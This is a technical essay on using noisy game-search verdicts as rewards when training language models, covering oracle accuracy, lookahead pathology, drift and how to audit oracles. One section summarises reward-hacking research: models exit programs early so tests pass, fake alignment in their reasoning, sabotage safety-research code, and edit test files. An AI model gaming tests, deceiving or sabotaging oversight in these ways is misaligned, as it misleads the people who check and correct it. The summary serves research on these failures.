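J is positive only if p is greater than k/m, the success rate of picking a move at random. If five of seven moves are sound, a random pick is right 71% of the time. An oracle that is right 70% of the time then has a J of about −0.01, so training on its verdicts would very slowly favour unsound moves. If only one of the seven moves were sound, the same 70% accuracy would give a J of 0.65. An oracle's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many moves are sound in each position.

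Sampling error that affects every move equally can't by itself take the oracle below the blind rate. A better move still has at least as good a chance of coming top as a worse one, so the error can reduce J to 0 but not below. In the position with O in the centre, once bias has cancelled the real gap between the corner and the edge, sampling error leaves J at about 0, and any further bias makes it negative.

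Unequal noise is an exception. Suppose a search values five sound moves correctly at 0 and estimates a sixth move, whose true value is −0.2, with a standard error of 0.3. The bad move ranks first 25% of the time and each sound move 15%, so J is −0.10. A tree search spends fewer simulations on moves that look bad, which makes their averages noisier. It also returns to a move that has had a lucky run, which tends to correct the luck. Which effect is stronger at N = 100 has to be measured.

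J also has to be measured within positions, because mixing easy positions with hard ones can make it negative even when the oracle never does worse than a blind pick. Suppose half of a model's moves come from openings where all nine moves are sound, and half from positions with one sound move and one unsound move, where the oracle picks the sound one 60% of the time. If the model chooses at random, the oracle rewards 27% of its sound moves and 40% of its unsound ones, so the pooled J is −0.13. This doesn't mean that training would reverse. The first version of the method did compare moves across different positions, but subtracting a shared average from the rewards doesn't change the expected direction of the update in any one position.

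In their revised paper, Yuan and colleagues tested pure noise during training on Sokoban by flipping the oracle's verdict on each legal move independently with a fixed probability.

| Training on Sokoban | J for legal moves | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 5.2% |
| Correct verdicts | 1.0 | 28.4% |
| 20% of verdicts flipped | 0.6 | 14.6% |
| 40% of verdicts flipped | 0.2 | 16.8% |

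Both noisy runs finished well above the base model, as the argument about noise predicts. The difference between them is within the error of the tests. But the base model's score could have fallen by only about five points, so this test could hardly have revealed a large decline. Illegal moves kept their penalty of −1, so part of the gain may come from learning to make legal moves. The revised method also includes a small KL penalty.

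Sampling error that affects all moves equally therefore probably didn't steadily push the tic-tac-toe model in the wrong direction until it played worse than before training. Bias or unequal noise could have. The remaining possibility is drift, in which the random part of each update moves the model in directions unrelated to good play. This can happen when the learning signal is weak, and the first version's main runs had no KL penalty to limit it.

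### Measurements that would separate luck, bias and drift

Running the same search many times on the same position would distinguish random error from bias. A top move that changes from run to run indicates random error, while the same unsound move coming top in most runs indicates bias. Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 legal positions, so an experimenter could test all of them and use an exact solver to mark the sound moves. Weighting each position by how often the model reaches it would give the average J that the model faced during training.

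Testing the trained model against different opponents can also help distinguish bias from drift. If the model learned to rely on careless opponents, it should do better than the base model against a random player and worse against a strong one. Drift would more likely make it worse against both. Repeating the N = 100 run would help too, because bias should produce similar weaknesses in each trained model, while drift should produce different ones each time.

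The most direct control would be to train a model on exact verdicts, some of them flipped at random to give the same J as the 100-simulation search. If that model improved while the one trained on the search declined, the pattern of the search's errors would explain the decline. Yuan and colleagues' revised paper takes a small step in this direction by reporting how well each oracle plays on its own, which the tic-tac-toe ablation does not report. The Sokoban and Sudoku oracles solve every puzzle, and the Minesweeper oracle, which sometimes has to guess, succeeds 78.6% of the time.

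All these predictions depend on how the tic-tac-toe search plays the simulated games and how it treats equal or nearly equal moves. The first version uses OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games and search algorithms. The guide to the published code, by Yuan and colleagues, describes the oracle as "rewarding actions with the best lookahead value", but doesn't specify how the search does either. The search code determines both, and if it accepts ties or doesn't play at random, part of the analysis above won't apply.

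### How other systems learn from a limited search

Researchers had trained models on search results long before this experiment. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to language models. A search guided by the model finds better answers than the model gives alone, and the model then learns to imitate only the successful attempts. A poor search therefore produces fewer good examples. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, by contrast, the search's evaluation of a move was itself the reward, and nothing later checked whether the move worked.

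AlphaZero-style searches also favour moves in proportion to how many simulations each received, rather than choosing the move with the highest average. In the earlier example of a 20-pass search, two lucky wins shifted the whole reward from move X to move Z. A target based on the share of passes would have changed much less, with X falling from 60% to 55% and Z rising from 15% to 23%.

KataGo, a Go program David Wu described in 2019, uses both small searches, with few simulations, and full ones when it plays against itself. It learns which moves to choose only from the full searches. The N = 100 run, by contrast, took all its move rewards from small searches.

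Search can still work with a small budget if the algorithm suits it. Danihelka and colleagues designed Gumbel AlphaZero, published in 2022, to improve a model's choices even with few simulations. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues adapt it to language models in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) and explain its two main changes. The algorithm adds random "Gumbel" noise to the model's own preferences to draw candidate moves without repetition. It then divides the simulations among them by Sequential Halving, which drops the weaker half of the candidates after each round. With eight candidates and 24 simulations, each candidate gets one simulation in the first round, the best four then get two more each, and the last two get another four each.

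Sequential Halving reduces the error by a limited amount. With eight moves and N = 100, an even split gives each move about 12 games, while Sequential Halving gives the two finalists about 28 each. By the earlier formula, that lowers the chance of misranking them from 31% to 23% if they differ by 0.2. Sequential Halving doesn't correct a bias in the games themselves. The model's own preferences may give more protection, because they remain part of the calculation and the search adjusts them rather than replacing them.

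VinePPO, a 2025 method from Kazemnejad and colleagues, avoids random play by using the model's own playouts, as the playout reward in the first version did. The estimates are noisy but right on average for that model. In the revised paper, Yuan and colleagues used three playouts per position and found that the model learned little from them. Its success rate rose from 5.2% to 6.8% in Sokoban and from 0.2% to 3.0% in Minesweeper. It solved no Sudoku puzzles before or after training, and the share of blank cells it filled correctly fell from 4.1% to 2.9%. Three playouts are more likely than 100 to miss rare successes. If one playout in a hundred succeeds on average, all three fail 97% of the time.

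The sampling-error formula also helps explain why 100 playouts improved the tic-tac-toe model in the first version while a 100-simulation search made it worse. The search had to divide its samples between the legal moves, so with nine moves the difference between two of its averages has a standard error of 0.42. With the same spread of results, the difference between two estimates from 100 playouts each has a standard error of 0.14. The search's estimates were therefore noisier, and they may also have been biased, so the comparison can't show whether noise or bias made the model worse.

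### When more search makes decisions worse

A larger search can be a worse oracle than a smaller one, contrary to what all the calculations so far imply, until the averages eventually converge to the right values. Game theorists call this lookahead pathology. They discovered it around 1980 in searches that examine every continuation to a fixed depth.

Nguyen and Ramanujan looked for it in UCT, using artificial games in which every position is a win for one side or the other. When a player has a winning move, each of the other moves loses with probability γ, which they call the critical rate. The number of losing moves in such a position ranges from none at γ = 0 to all but one at γ = 1. They generated 500 games, each 50 moves deep, for each combination of settings and recorded how often UCT chose a correct first move with budgets from 10 to 100,000 simulations.

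At γ = 1, more search led to worse decisions regardless of the other settings. At γ = 0.9, it did so mainly when positions had many legal moves and UCT explored widely. At γ = 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

The cause is averaging. Just after a good move, many more positions are winning than just after a bad one. But both players go on having chances to make mistakes, so the two groups come to look alike. From the formulas that Nguyen and Ramanujan give, the difference in the share of winning positions shrinks with each further move by a factor of

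$$k = 1 - \gamma\left(1 - \frac{1}{b}\right)$$

where b is the number of legal moves. With γ = 1 and b = 2, it halves at every level. After ten levels it is about a thousandth of its original size. A small search averages over shallow positions, where the difference is still plain. If a larger search explores too evenly, its average consists mostly of deep positions, where the difference has almost gone.

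Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that this happens at γ = 1 even when the search evaluates every position perfectly, as long as the exploration constant is large enough. The proof needs a constant of about 330 for N = 100, compared with the textbook value of √2, but in the experiments the effect appeared at much lower values.

UCT is unlikely to get worse with more search in tic-tac-toe. A game lasts at most nine moves, so the search soon reaches final results and doesn't have to average over uncertain positions. Many alternatives to a sound move are also safe. In the position with O in the centre, two of the five alternatives to a given sound move lose, and in the opening none do. The steady improvement from 100 to 10,000 simulations in the ablation is therefore expected, and it is weak evidence about harder games. In chess, Nguyen and Ramanujan estimate that 40% to 50% of the positions they sampled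 have a critical rate above 0.9. They haven't shown that UCT gets worse with more search in chess, and they found few signs of this effect in an older family of artificial games.

In a more practical case, Ugadiarov and colleagues used AlphaZero-style search to help Llama2-7B, an older open language model, solve school maths problems from GSM8K and a number puzzle called Game24. A neural network estimated the value of each partial solution. They compared the standard search with their version of Gumbel AlphaZero at three search budgets.

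| Search | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, standard | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K, Gumbel version | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| Game24, standard | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Game24, Gumbel version | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

The standard search scored about three points lower on GSM8K with the large budget than with the medium one. Its drop on Game24 was little more than the spread between settings. Ugadiarov and colleagues examined its failures and found that it had concentrated on a few options and neglected better ones, the opposite of the over-exploration in the artificial games. Replacing Sequential Halving with the standard selection rule lowered their version's GSM8K score by 4.7 points, while removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7.

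They describe the decline as a failure to scale with the search budget, but the larger budgets also allowed wider and deeper trees, so the number of simulations wasn't the only thing that changed. They also used the search to answer questions, not to reward a model in training, so the experiment doesn't measure what a model would have learned from the worse verdicts.

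## Whether and how the damage reaches tasks outside training

A model uses the same parameters to play tic-tac-toe and to answer chemistry questions, so training on one can change how it does the other. With GRPO, this can happen because a verdict on a move changes the probability of all the reasoning that led to it, and some of that reasoning ("let me check what happens next") is useful in many tasks.

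This means the damage can spread to tasks outside training, but it won't necessarily do so. The model trained with the 100-simulation oracle did worse on all seven general benchmarks, but this was only one model, and training on the same game with a better oracle raised most of those scores. Results from other experiments are mixed.

### A large fall after noisy maths training

The biggest reported loss comes from Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model, on DeepScaleR, a collection of maths problems. They used GRPO with eight answers per problem, a small KL penalty and one pass through the data, and randomly flipped some of the checker's verdicts. The paper doesn't restate the noise rates for this test, but by default the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers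 and rejects 20% of right ones, so J is 0.7.

They then gave the model four multiple-choice tests that have little to do with the training problems. MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects, ARC-Challenge has school science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

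| Training | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 60.7 | 73.9 | 55.0 | 28.4 |
| Correct rewards | 61.1 | 73.9 | 55.9 | 29.1 |
| Noisy rewards | 50.0 | 43.9 | 33.9 | 19.4 |
| Noisy rewards, backward correction | 60.8 | 73.8 | 55.6 | 28.8 |
| Noisy rewards, forward correction | 61.3 | 74.2 | 56.1 | 29.2 |

The model trained on noisy rewards lost between 9 and 30 points. The other four rows differ by at most 1.1 points on every test, so chance variation in the testing is very unlikely to explain the losses. Maths training itself did no harm, since training with correct rewards left all four scores level or slightly higher.

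Whether the model lost knowledge is less clear. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, but this model scored 19.4%. GPQA is a small test and chance may account for some of the shortfall, but a score below guessing suggests that some replies contained no answer the scoring software could read. If the model knew as much as before but failed to give a readable answer 18% of the time on MMLU, 41% on ARC-Challenge, 38% on HellaSwag and 32% on GPQA, its scores would match those in the table. Cai and colleagues don't report how many replies had no readable answer.

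The two corrected runs used equally noisy verdicts and lost nothing. The backward correction rescales each reward using the verifier's error rates. Cai and colleagues point out that ordinary GRPO would cancel this rescaling when it divides by the group's standard deviation, so they replaced that divisor with a fixed or slowly changing one. With constant error rates, the correction then multiplies every advantage by the same number. The new divisor or the overall size of the updates must therefore have prevented the loss, not any information about which verdicts were wrong.

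Dividing by the group's standard deviation is risky when a weak model meets a noisy verifier. A group of eight wrong answers should produce no update, but a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers will accept at least one of the eight 57% of the time, and a lone accepted answer gets an advantage of +2.65. On Cai and colleagues' maths tests, the base Llama model found a right answer within eight attempts on only 23% of problems. If the training problems were about as hard, then some 44% of all groups contained no right answer and still pushed the model towards a wrong one picked by chance. That is nearly twice the share of groups with anything to learn from. (DeepScaleR may be easier than the tests, which would make the imbalance smaller.)

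Even so, the new divisor is a small change to have prevented a 30-point loss on ARC-Challenge. The uncorrected run may have collapsed in a way that a second run would not. Cai and colleagues average their main maths results over five seeds but give no error bars for these four tests.

Llama may also be unusually fragile. In a separate experiment, Cai and colleagues used a language model's verdicts as the reward. Llama's average on six maths tests fell from 12.6% to 8.7%, while three Qwen models improved by 4 to 7 points. Lv and colleagues' Llama model also collapsed under noise that their Qwen models tolerated. Cai and colleagues report general ability only for Llama.

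The judge's error counts help explain Llama's fall. Cai and colleagues checked the judge, a language-model verifier, on 500 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found 168 false positives and 81 false negatives. Gupta and Joshi cite these as 33.6% and 16.2%, which are shares of all 500 answers. Treating them as error rates would make J about 0.50. But the Qwen model gets about 52% of these problems right, so the judge accepted about 70% of the wrong answers and rejected about 31% of the right ones, which makes J roughly zero. By the same reasoning, J for the rule-based checker is about 0.80, not 0.90. If the judge was as poor on Llama's answers, its rewards carried almost no information.

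### Flawed rewards that did no visible harm elsewhere

Yuan and colleagues also report several results that count against damage spreading to other tasks. Their noisiest reward besides the weak oracle came from the model's own quick playouts, which did worse than outcome rewards in Sudoku. The Sudoku model trained on playouts still averaged 61.2% on the seven general benchmarks, slightly above the base model's 60.9%, which suggests that noise in a game's rewards doesn't generally spread to other skills.

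They also tested it on two tasks that require many steps. On ALFWorld, a text simulator of household errands, it succeeded 25.2% of the time, compared with 24.2% for the base model. On WebShop, a mock online shop, it scored 30.2 against the base model's 27.4. The ALFWorld difference is well within the test's error, so it is best read as no change. The playout-trained models for tic-tac-toe and Minesweeper also did at least as well as the base model on both tasks. Yuan and colleagues don't report either test for the model trained with the 100-simulation oracle, so they don't show whether its losses extend beyond exams.

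Two experiments showed clear losses on other tasks after training on flawed rewards, one moderate and one very large. Several other flawed rewards did not affect performance on other tasks. Four explanations could account for the losses. More than one can be true, and the best one may differ between the two experiments.

### Rewards that count against looking ahead

In the tic-tac-toe position with O in the centre, a search that relies on random games can prefer the losing corner. It then rewards careless reasoning that overlooks X's block and makes careful reasoning less likely. If this happened in enough positions, the model could lose the habit of checking what comes next, which is also useful in maths.

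If this explanation is right, the model should consider fewer replies in its written reasoning, and its biggest losses should be on problems with many dependent steps. The benchmark results fit the second prediction. The weakest-oracle model's odds of a right answer fell by about a quarter on the two AIME exams, 15% on MATH-500, 13% on GSM8K and only 3% on MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge. Comparing odds allows for some tests being much easier than others.

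Some evidence also suggests that games can teach reasoning habits. The model that Yuan and colleagues trained with the Sudoku oracle improved from 43.1% to 50.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA. They suggest that ruling out digits resembles ruling out wrong options in a multiple-choice question. The Minesweeper model, which also had to eliminate possibilities, reached 48.3%. If games do teach this habit, training with a bad oracle could weaken it.

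The weak point of this explanation is that it requires the search to be biased against look-ahead, not just unreliable. By the rough estimate given earlier for the position with O in the centre, a 100-simulation search values the losing corner and the drawing edge about equally. It would then reward careful reasoning about as often as careless reasoning, which removes the incentive to look ahead but doesn't penalise looking ahead. An easy check would be to count how often each model considers the opponent's reply before and after training, but Yuan and colleagues don't report one.

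### Drift away from the base model

Training can also damage other skills without teaching any particular bad habit, because each update changes parameters that many tasks share. When the reward is mostly noise, these changes accumulate without the improvement that an informative reward would bring.

Researchers call the loss of old skills during new training forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model will forget, and found one that needs no data from the old tasks. It is the KL divergence between the base model π₀ and the trained model π, measured on the new task:

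$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here x is a prompt from the new task and y is an answer that the base model writes. D is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. If the trained model gives each of the base model's answers half the probability that the base model does, D is ln 2, or about 0.69.

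Most of the evidence comes from a toy experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognise both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even one and any odd digit for an odd one. Many different ways of answering were therefore equally correct, but some were much closer to the original network's than others. Across different training methods, D explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The size of the change in the parameters explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure.

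The researchers also worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point. Training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that distance matters more than the choice of algorithm. The relationship was weaker in language models, where D explained 71% of the variation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 (about 27% of the variation) across its models, methods and datasets, and notes that a larger distance didn't always mean more forgetting. Distance is a useful warning sign, but two models equally far from the base can differ a lot in what they have lost.

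Reinforcement learning usually keeps a model close to its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, with GRPO, a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. Its scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as it improved, whereas supervised training to the same level on the new task lowered them much more. The tic-tac-toe ablation also had no KL penalty, but this result shows that omitting the penalty is not enough to cause harm when the rewards are right.

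Shenfeld and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the pattern. Under suitable conditions, training on a fixed right-or-wrong reward leads to the policy closest to the base model among all those that always earn the reward. In the simplest case, this policy is what remains after deleting every unrewarded answer and scaling up the rest. If the base model earns the reward with probability a, then the distance to that policy is

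$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0) = \ln\frac{1}{a}$$

A model that already earns the reward half the time needs to move 0.69, and one that earns it a tenth of the time needs to move 2.3. (This KL runs in the opposite direction from D, but in the toy experiment it predicted forgetting almost as well.)

The theorem doesn't require the reward to be correct. An oracle that always approves the same losing moves gives the model a fixed target, and reaching that target takes the model no further from the base model than a correct oracle with the same approval rate would. The model would play badly but might keep its other skills. If an oracle's verdict on the same move varies from one search to the next, no policy satisfies it every time. The theorem then gives no stopping point, and the random part of each update keeps moving the model. The drift explanation therefore implies that an inconsistent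 oracle should do more damage outside the game than a consistently wrong one. This is an inference from the theorem, and Shenfeld and colleagues don't test flawed rewards.

Drift fits the Llama result fairly well. By the estimate above, a large share of the updates may have been pure chance, and Cai and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Their small KL penalty evidently didn't prevent the damage.

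The drift explanation fits the tic-tac-toe result less well. Yuan and colleagues used a peak learning rate one-fifteenth as high, and the same schedule for all three oracles. Random steps also tend to cancel, so 100 of them carry a model roughly as far as 10 steps in a straight line. The model trained with the best oracle had the more consistent signal, so it may well have moved further from the base model than the one trained with the worst oracle, yet it improved. Distance alone can't explain that. For drift to be the cause, a short random move would have to do more harm than a longer one in a consistent direction, which is plausible but isn't the claim Shenfeld and colleagues tested. They also say that nobody yet knows why moving on the new task disrupts old skills.

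### Answers that become shorter or go unfinished

A model can score worse because it writes differently, even if it can still solve the problems. It might stop reasoning too early, keep writing until the software cuts it off, or put its answer where the scorer doesn't read it. The Llama model's below-chance score on GPQA is the best sign of this so far.

The prompt is one plausible reason the tic-tac-toe model got worse at other tasks. Yuan and colleagues told the model to "keep your thinking process concise". With an accurate oracle, a model that thinks too briefly picks worse moves and gets less reward, so training discourages brevity. With an oracle whose verdicts hardly depend on the quality of the move, short reasoning gets nearly as much reward as long reasoning. The model could then drift towards brief answers and carry the habit into exams where long derivations help. Zhu and Kang's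 models did write shorter answers after training on bad labels, which is consistent with this explanation.

The models trained with better oracles received the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't have caused the damage. The reward also doesn't directly favour short reasoning, so the model could equally have drifted towards longer answers.

Answer length is the easiest explanation to check. An experimenter would record the length of every answer and the share that end properly, then compare the two models on the problems both finished. If the loss disappears on those problems, or when the length limit is raised, the model has kept most of its ability. If the answers are too short, asking the model to reason for longer should recover some of the lost score.

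### Noise in the tests

The last possibility is that part of the loss isn't real. We can rule this out for the 30-point drop on ARC-Challenge, but it is worth checking for the tic-tac-toe model, whose losses on individual benchmarks were often only about two standard errors.

The average across benchmarks is more reliable than any single benchmark. It fell by nearly 2.5 points, roughly four times the standard error of the change, which is about 0.6 points. I estimated that error from the spreads that Yuan and colleagues publish, allowing for the size of the two benchmarks they ran only once. Test noise may have exaggerated the two AIME losses, but it is unlikely to have produced the whole pattern. The standard error doesn't include chance variation between training runs, which retesting the same trained model can't reveal.

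### A random-reward run at the same distance

Drift and lost look-ahead would both make a model worse at everything, so more tests of the same model won't distinguish them, but a control run can. The experimenter would first measure D for the model trained with the 100-simulation oracle, using the base model's own replies to a sample of tic-tac-toe positions. This requires only the probabilities that the two models assign to those replies. The experimenter would then train fresh copies of the base model on random rewards, with the same approval rate and settings, and stop each one when it reaches the same D. Random rewards can't favour or penalise any kind of reasoning, so any performance these copies lose comes from drift alone.

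| Explanation | Random-reward runs at the same distance | What should shrink the original loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards count against look-ahead | Little or no loss | Better verdicts in positions that need look-ahead |
| Drift | A similar loss | A KL penalty or an earlier stop |
| Shorter or unfinished answers | A loss only if answer lengths change in the same way | Scoring finished answers only, or prompting for longer reasoning |
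| Noise in the tests | No loss beyond chance | Retesting with many more attempts |

Random steps cancel, so the control may need many more updates to travel the same distance. Different random runs will also move in different directions, so several seeds are essential. Random rewards have raised some Qwen models' maths scores, so a result for Qwen3-4B may not hold for Llama. Because distance predicts forgetting only moderately well in language models, a small difference between the control and the original would prove little.

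A third run, trained on exact verdicts and stopped at the same distance, would help with the last problem. If that run improved on the general benchmarks while the random-reward runs got worse, distance alone could not be the cause of the decline, and the direction of movement would have to matter.

The experiment would take little compute, because the original runs were small. If the model checkpoints Yuan and colleagues published include the 100-simulation model, the first measurement needs no training.

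### When cheating spreads to other conduct

The results so far concern skill, but training on a flawed reward can also change how a model behaves, for instance whether it deceives its users. The evidence for this comes from models that learned to exploit loopholes, and it may not apply to training on noisy verdicts.

The best-known study is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic. They started with a pretrained model and taught it ways to cheat on coding tasks, either by training it on synthetic documents describing the tricks or by mentioning them in the prompt. One trick was to make a program exit early with a code that the test software treats as success. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, chosen because these tricks worked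 there.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, its behaviour got worse on tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. It co-operated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked simple questions about its goals, it produced deceptive reasoning in about half of its responses, pretending to be aligned while privately planning otherwise. When given work on a safety research codebase, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time, in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect.

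Ordinary safety training only partly repaired the damage. After training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but remained misaligned in some agentic tasks. Three measures worked better: preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated almost all the time, but its misalignment on other tests fell by 75% to 90%.

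The rewards and the cheating were almost the same with and without the inoculation prompt, so neither the false positives nor the cheating itself can be the whole cause of the damage outside training. The prompt changed the context in which the model cheated. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that a model that learns to do something it associates with bad behaviour also becomes more likely to do other things with the same association, and that permission to cheat weakens the link. The researchers gave the model knowledge of the tricks, so the study doesn't measure how often a model would discover them unaided.

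A noisy game search gives a model no such opportunity. If the search wrongly approves a losing corner, the model that played it hasn't tampered with anything, and nothing links the move to dishonesty. The model may become a worse player, and perhaps a worse reasoner, but the mechanism in the Anthropic study gives no reason to expect deception. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues tested for deception. The padding habit that Arunkumar and colleagues' model carried over to real access policies is an intermediate case, because the model learned it as a way to satisfy a faulty verifier, but the habit spread only to a closely related task.

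To study how cheating spreads, an experimenter needs a task where they can tell every cheat from every honest success. *Countdown-Code* (2026) provides a small one. The model must reach a target number by combining given numbers with ordinary arithmetic, using each exactly once. For example, it can reach 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7. The puzzle is in one file and the code that tests the answer is in another, and the model can change both.

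The training reward, R_proxy, is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, R_true, is 1 only if the expression equals the target and uses the numbers correctly, which a program can check exactly. *Countdown-Code* defines reward hacking as any attempt where

$$R_{\text{proxy}} = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad R_{\text{true}} = 0$$

Here the model can raise the false positive rate by editing the test. Ordinary maths training has no equivalent, because a model that can only submit an answer has no test file to rewrite. With random noise, the false positive rate stays the same whatever the model writes.

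An experiment with the same puzzle could therefore separate the effects of loopholes from those of noise. One copy of a model would train with access to the test file. A second would train with the file locked, while the experimenter accepted wrong answers at random as often as the first copy's cheating succeeded. Both would receive the same share of undeserved rewards, but only the first would get them by cheating. Testing both copies on unrelated exams and on conduct tests like Anthropic's would show whether undeserved rewards alone can damage skill or conduct, or whether the model has to learn to cheat.

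## How to set and check an oracle before training

An exact solver for tic-tac-toe takes an afternoon to write, and a team that only wants a model to play tic-tac-toe well should use one as the oracle. Most larger games have no such solver, so the team has to use a search and choose how many simulations to run. A very strong search takes too much compute to run on every move the model makes in training, but the team can run one on a few hundred moves beforehand to estimate how often a smaller search will give the wrong verdict.

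### Checking verdicts on the model's own moves

The sample should come from games that the base model plays against its training opponent. An oracle's error rates depend on which wrong moves it has to judge, and a search that is accurate on positions from expert games may misjudge a small language model's blunders. Some positions from a stronger player's games are worth adding, because the model will reach similar ones if training works. Illegal moves and unreadable replies should be counted separately. The rules of the game exclude them without any search, so including them would make the search look more accurate than it is.

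The reference solver then labels each move as sound or unsound, and the oracle evaluates the same moves. If there is no exact solver, the reference can be the same search with a budget a hundred times larger. A different program is safer because it is less likely to share the search's biases.

Suppose the team takes one type of position, such as middle-game positions with two sound moves, and draws one of the model's moves from each until it has 400 sound moves and 400 unsound ones. The oracle rewards 80% of the sound moves and 30% of the unsound ones. The false negative rate is 20%, the false positive rate is 30%, and J is 0.50. The standard error of J is

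$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{400}+\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{400}}\approx 0.030$$

and the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from about 0.44 to 0.56.

The formula assumes independent errors, so the team draws only one move from each position. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53. If the team instead drew eight moves from each position, and the oracle's errors had the same correlation, 800 moves would provide about as much information as 170 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 0.37 to 0.63.

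An oracle can also be misleading in one type of position even if its overall J is positive. For example, an overall J of 0.50 could come from a J of 0.59 in 90% of positions and −0.30 in the other 10%, where training would make the model worse. Useful ways to sort positions include the stage of the game, the number of sound moves, and whether a tempting move loses to a single reply. If 800 moves were split evenly between eight types, each type's J would be uncertain by about ±0.17, which is precise enough to detect a badly misleading type but not to rank the others.

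Arunkumar and colleagues ran a similar audit on their weakened verifiers. For right-or-wrong verdicts, their selection error (the chance that a verifier scores the worse output higher, counting ties as half) equals (1 − J)/2, so a J of 0.50 gives a selection error of 0.25.

The audit used explanations generated with known faults for 60 cases, rather than a sample of the model's own outputs. Some explanations left out reasons, some cited irrelevant features and some stated the wrong decision. This could reveal that a verifier tolerates padding before any model had started to pad. For a game, the equivalent is to add to the test set losing moves that look strong, even if the base model rarely plays them.

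Selection error alone did not distinguish the padding-prone verifier, which the model learned to exploit, from the verifiers with random errors. Its selection error was 0.208, between those of the verifiers that flipped 15% and 30% of citations at random (0.143 and 0.308). The researchers therefore also recorded whether each verifier scored explanations too high or too low on average, and used the two measures together.

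That combination correctly predicted one result the researchers did not expect. At the start of training, a language-model judge gave the model's explanations an average score of 0.884 when the true average was 0.731, so the researchers expected the model to exploit the judge. In the audit, however, the judge had a selection error of only 0.090 and scored slightly too low on average, which suggested that training with it would do no harm. The trained model did as well as those trained on exact rewards.

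For a game search, repeated runs on the same position replace the second measure. Before training starts, someone should manually check any unsound move that the search ranks first in nearly every run.

### Doubling the budget until the verdicts settle

To choose N, the team can start with a small value, search each sampled position twice with different random seeds, then double N and repeat. The table uses the simplified calculation from the analysis of sampling error. It assumes that nine moves share the simulations and that the true difference between the two moves compared is 0.2.

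| N | Two moves in the wrong order | Two searches disagree on the order |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32% | 43% |
| 200 | 25% | 38% |
| 400 | 17% | 29% |
| 800 | 9% | 17% |
| 1,600 | 3% | 6% |
| 3,200 | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The last column can be computed without a reference solver, so it is practical for any game. Its values fall slowly at first, so a small improvement from one doubling to the next doesn't mean that the verdicts have stopped changing.

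Stable verdicts are necessary but not sufficient, because two searches with the same bias can agree and both be wrong. On the positions with reference labels, J should rise with N and then level off. If J falls as N doubles, the cause may be lookahead pathology, and the remedy is a different selection rule, not a larger budget.

### Ties and close decisions

Extra simulations can't separate moves of equal value, so the oracle should accept every move that the reference solver marks as equally good.

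Nearly equal moves are harder. If each of two moves has n simulated games and the results have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2/n). For a difference of Δ to be at least two standard errors,

$$n = \frac{8}{\Delta^2}$$

Detecting a difference of 0.2 between moves takes 200 games per move, and detecting a difference of 0.05 takes 3,200. Using the same number of games for every position therefore means playing too many in easy positions and too few in close ones. It is more efficient to start with a modest number in every position and play more, up to a limit, only where the top moves are within two standard errors of each other.

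In some positions, the search will reach its limit without deciding between the two leading moves. Leaving those moves out of training is safer than having the oracle accept both. In the earlier tic-tac-toe example, a 100-simulation search gave a losing corner and a drawing edge about the same value, so accepting both would reward a losing move.

The software has to exclude an undecided move from both the average and the update, because a reward of 0 would treat it like a refused move. Suppose a group of four moves from one position has one accepted, two refused and one undecided. If the undecided move gets a reward of 0, GRPO gives it an advantage of −0.58, the same as the two refused moves. If the software excludes it, the other three moves get advantages of +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, and the undecided move has no effect on the update. However, the model then learns nothing from the most finely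 balanced positions.

### The price of a larger search

For tic-tac-toe, a small search budget saves almost no time. The runs by Yuan and colleagues had 12,800 games, and a player makes at most four or five moves in each, so a run needs at most about 58,000 verdicts. With N simulations per verdict, that is 5.8 million simulations at N = 100, 58 million at N = 1,000 and 580 million at N = 10,000. If one processor core runs 100,000 simulations a second, which seems a modest guess for such a small game, these take about one minute, ten minutes and 1.6 hours. The searches can also run in parallel.

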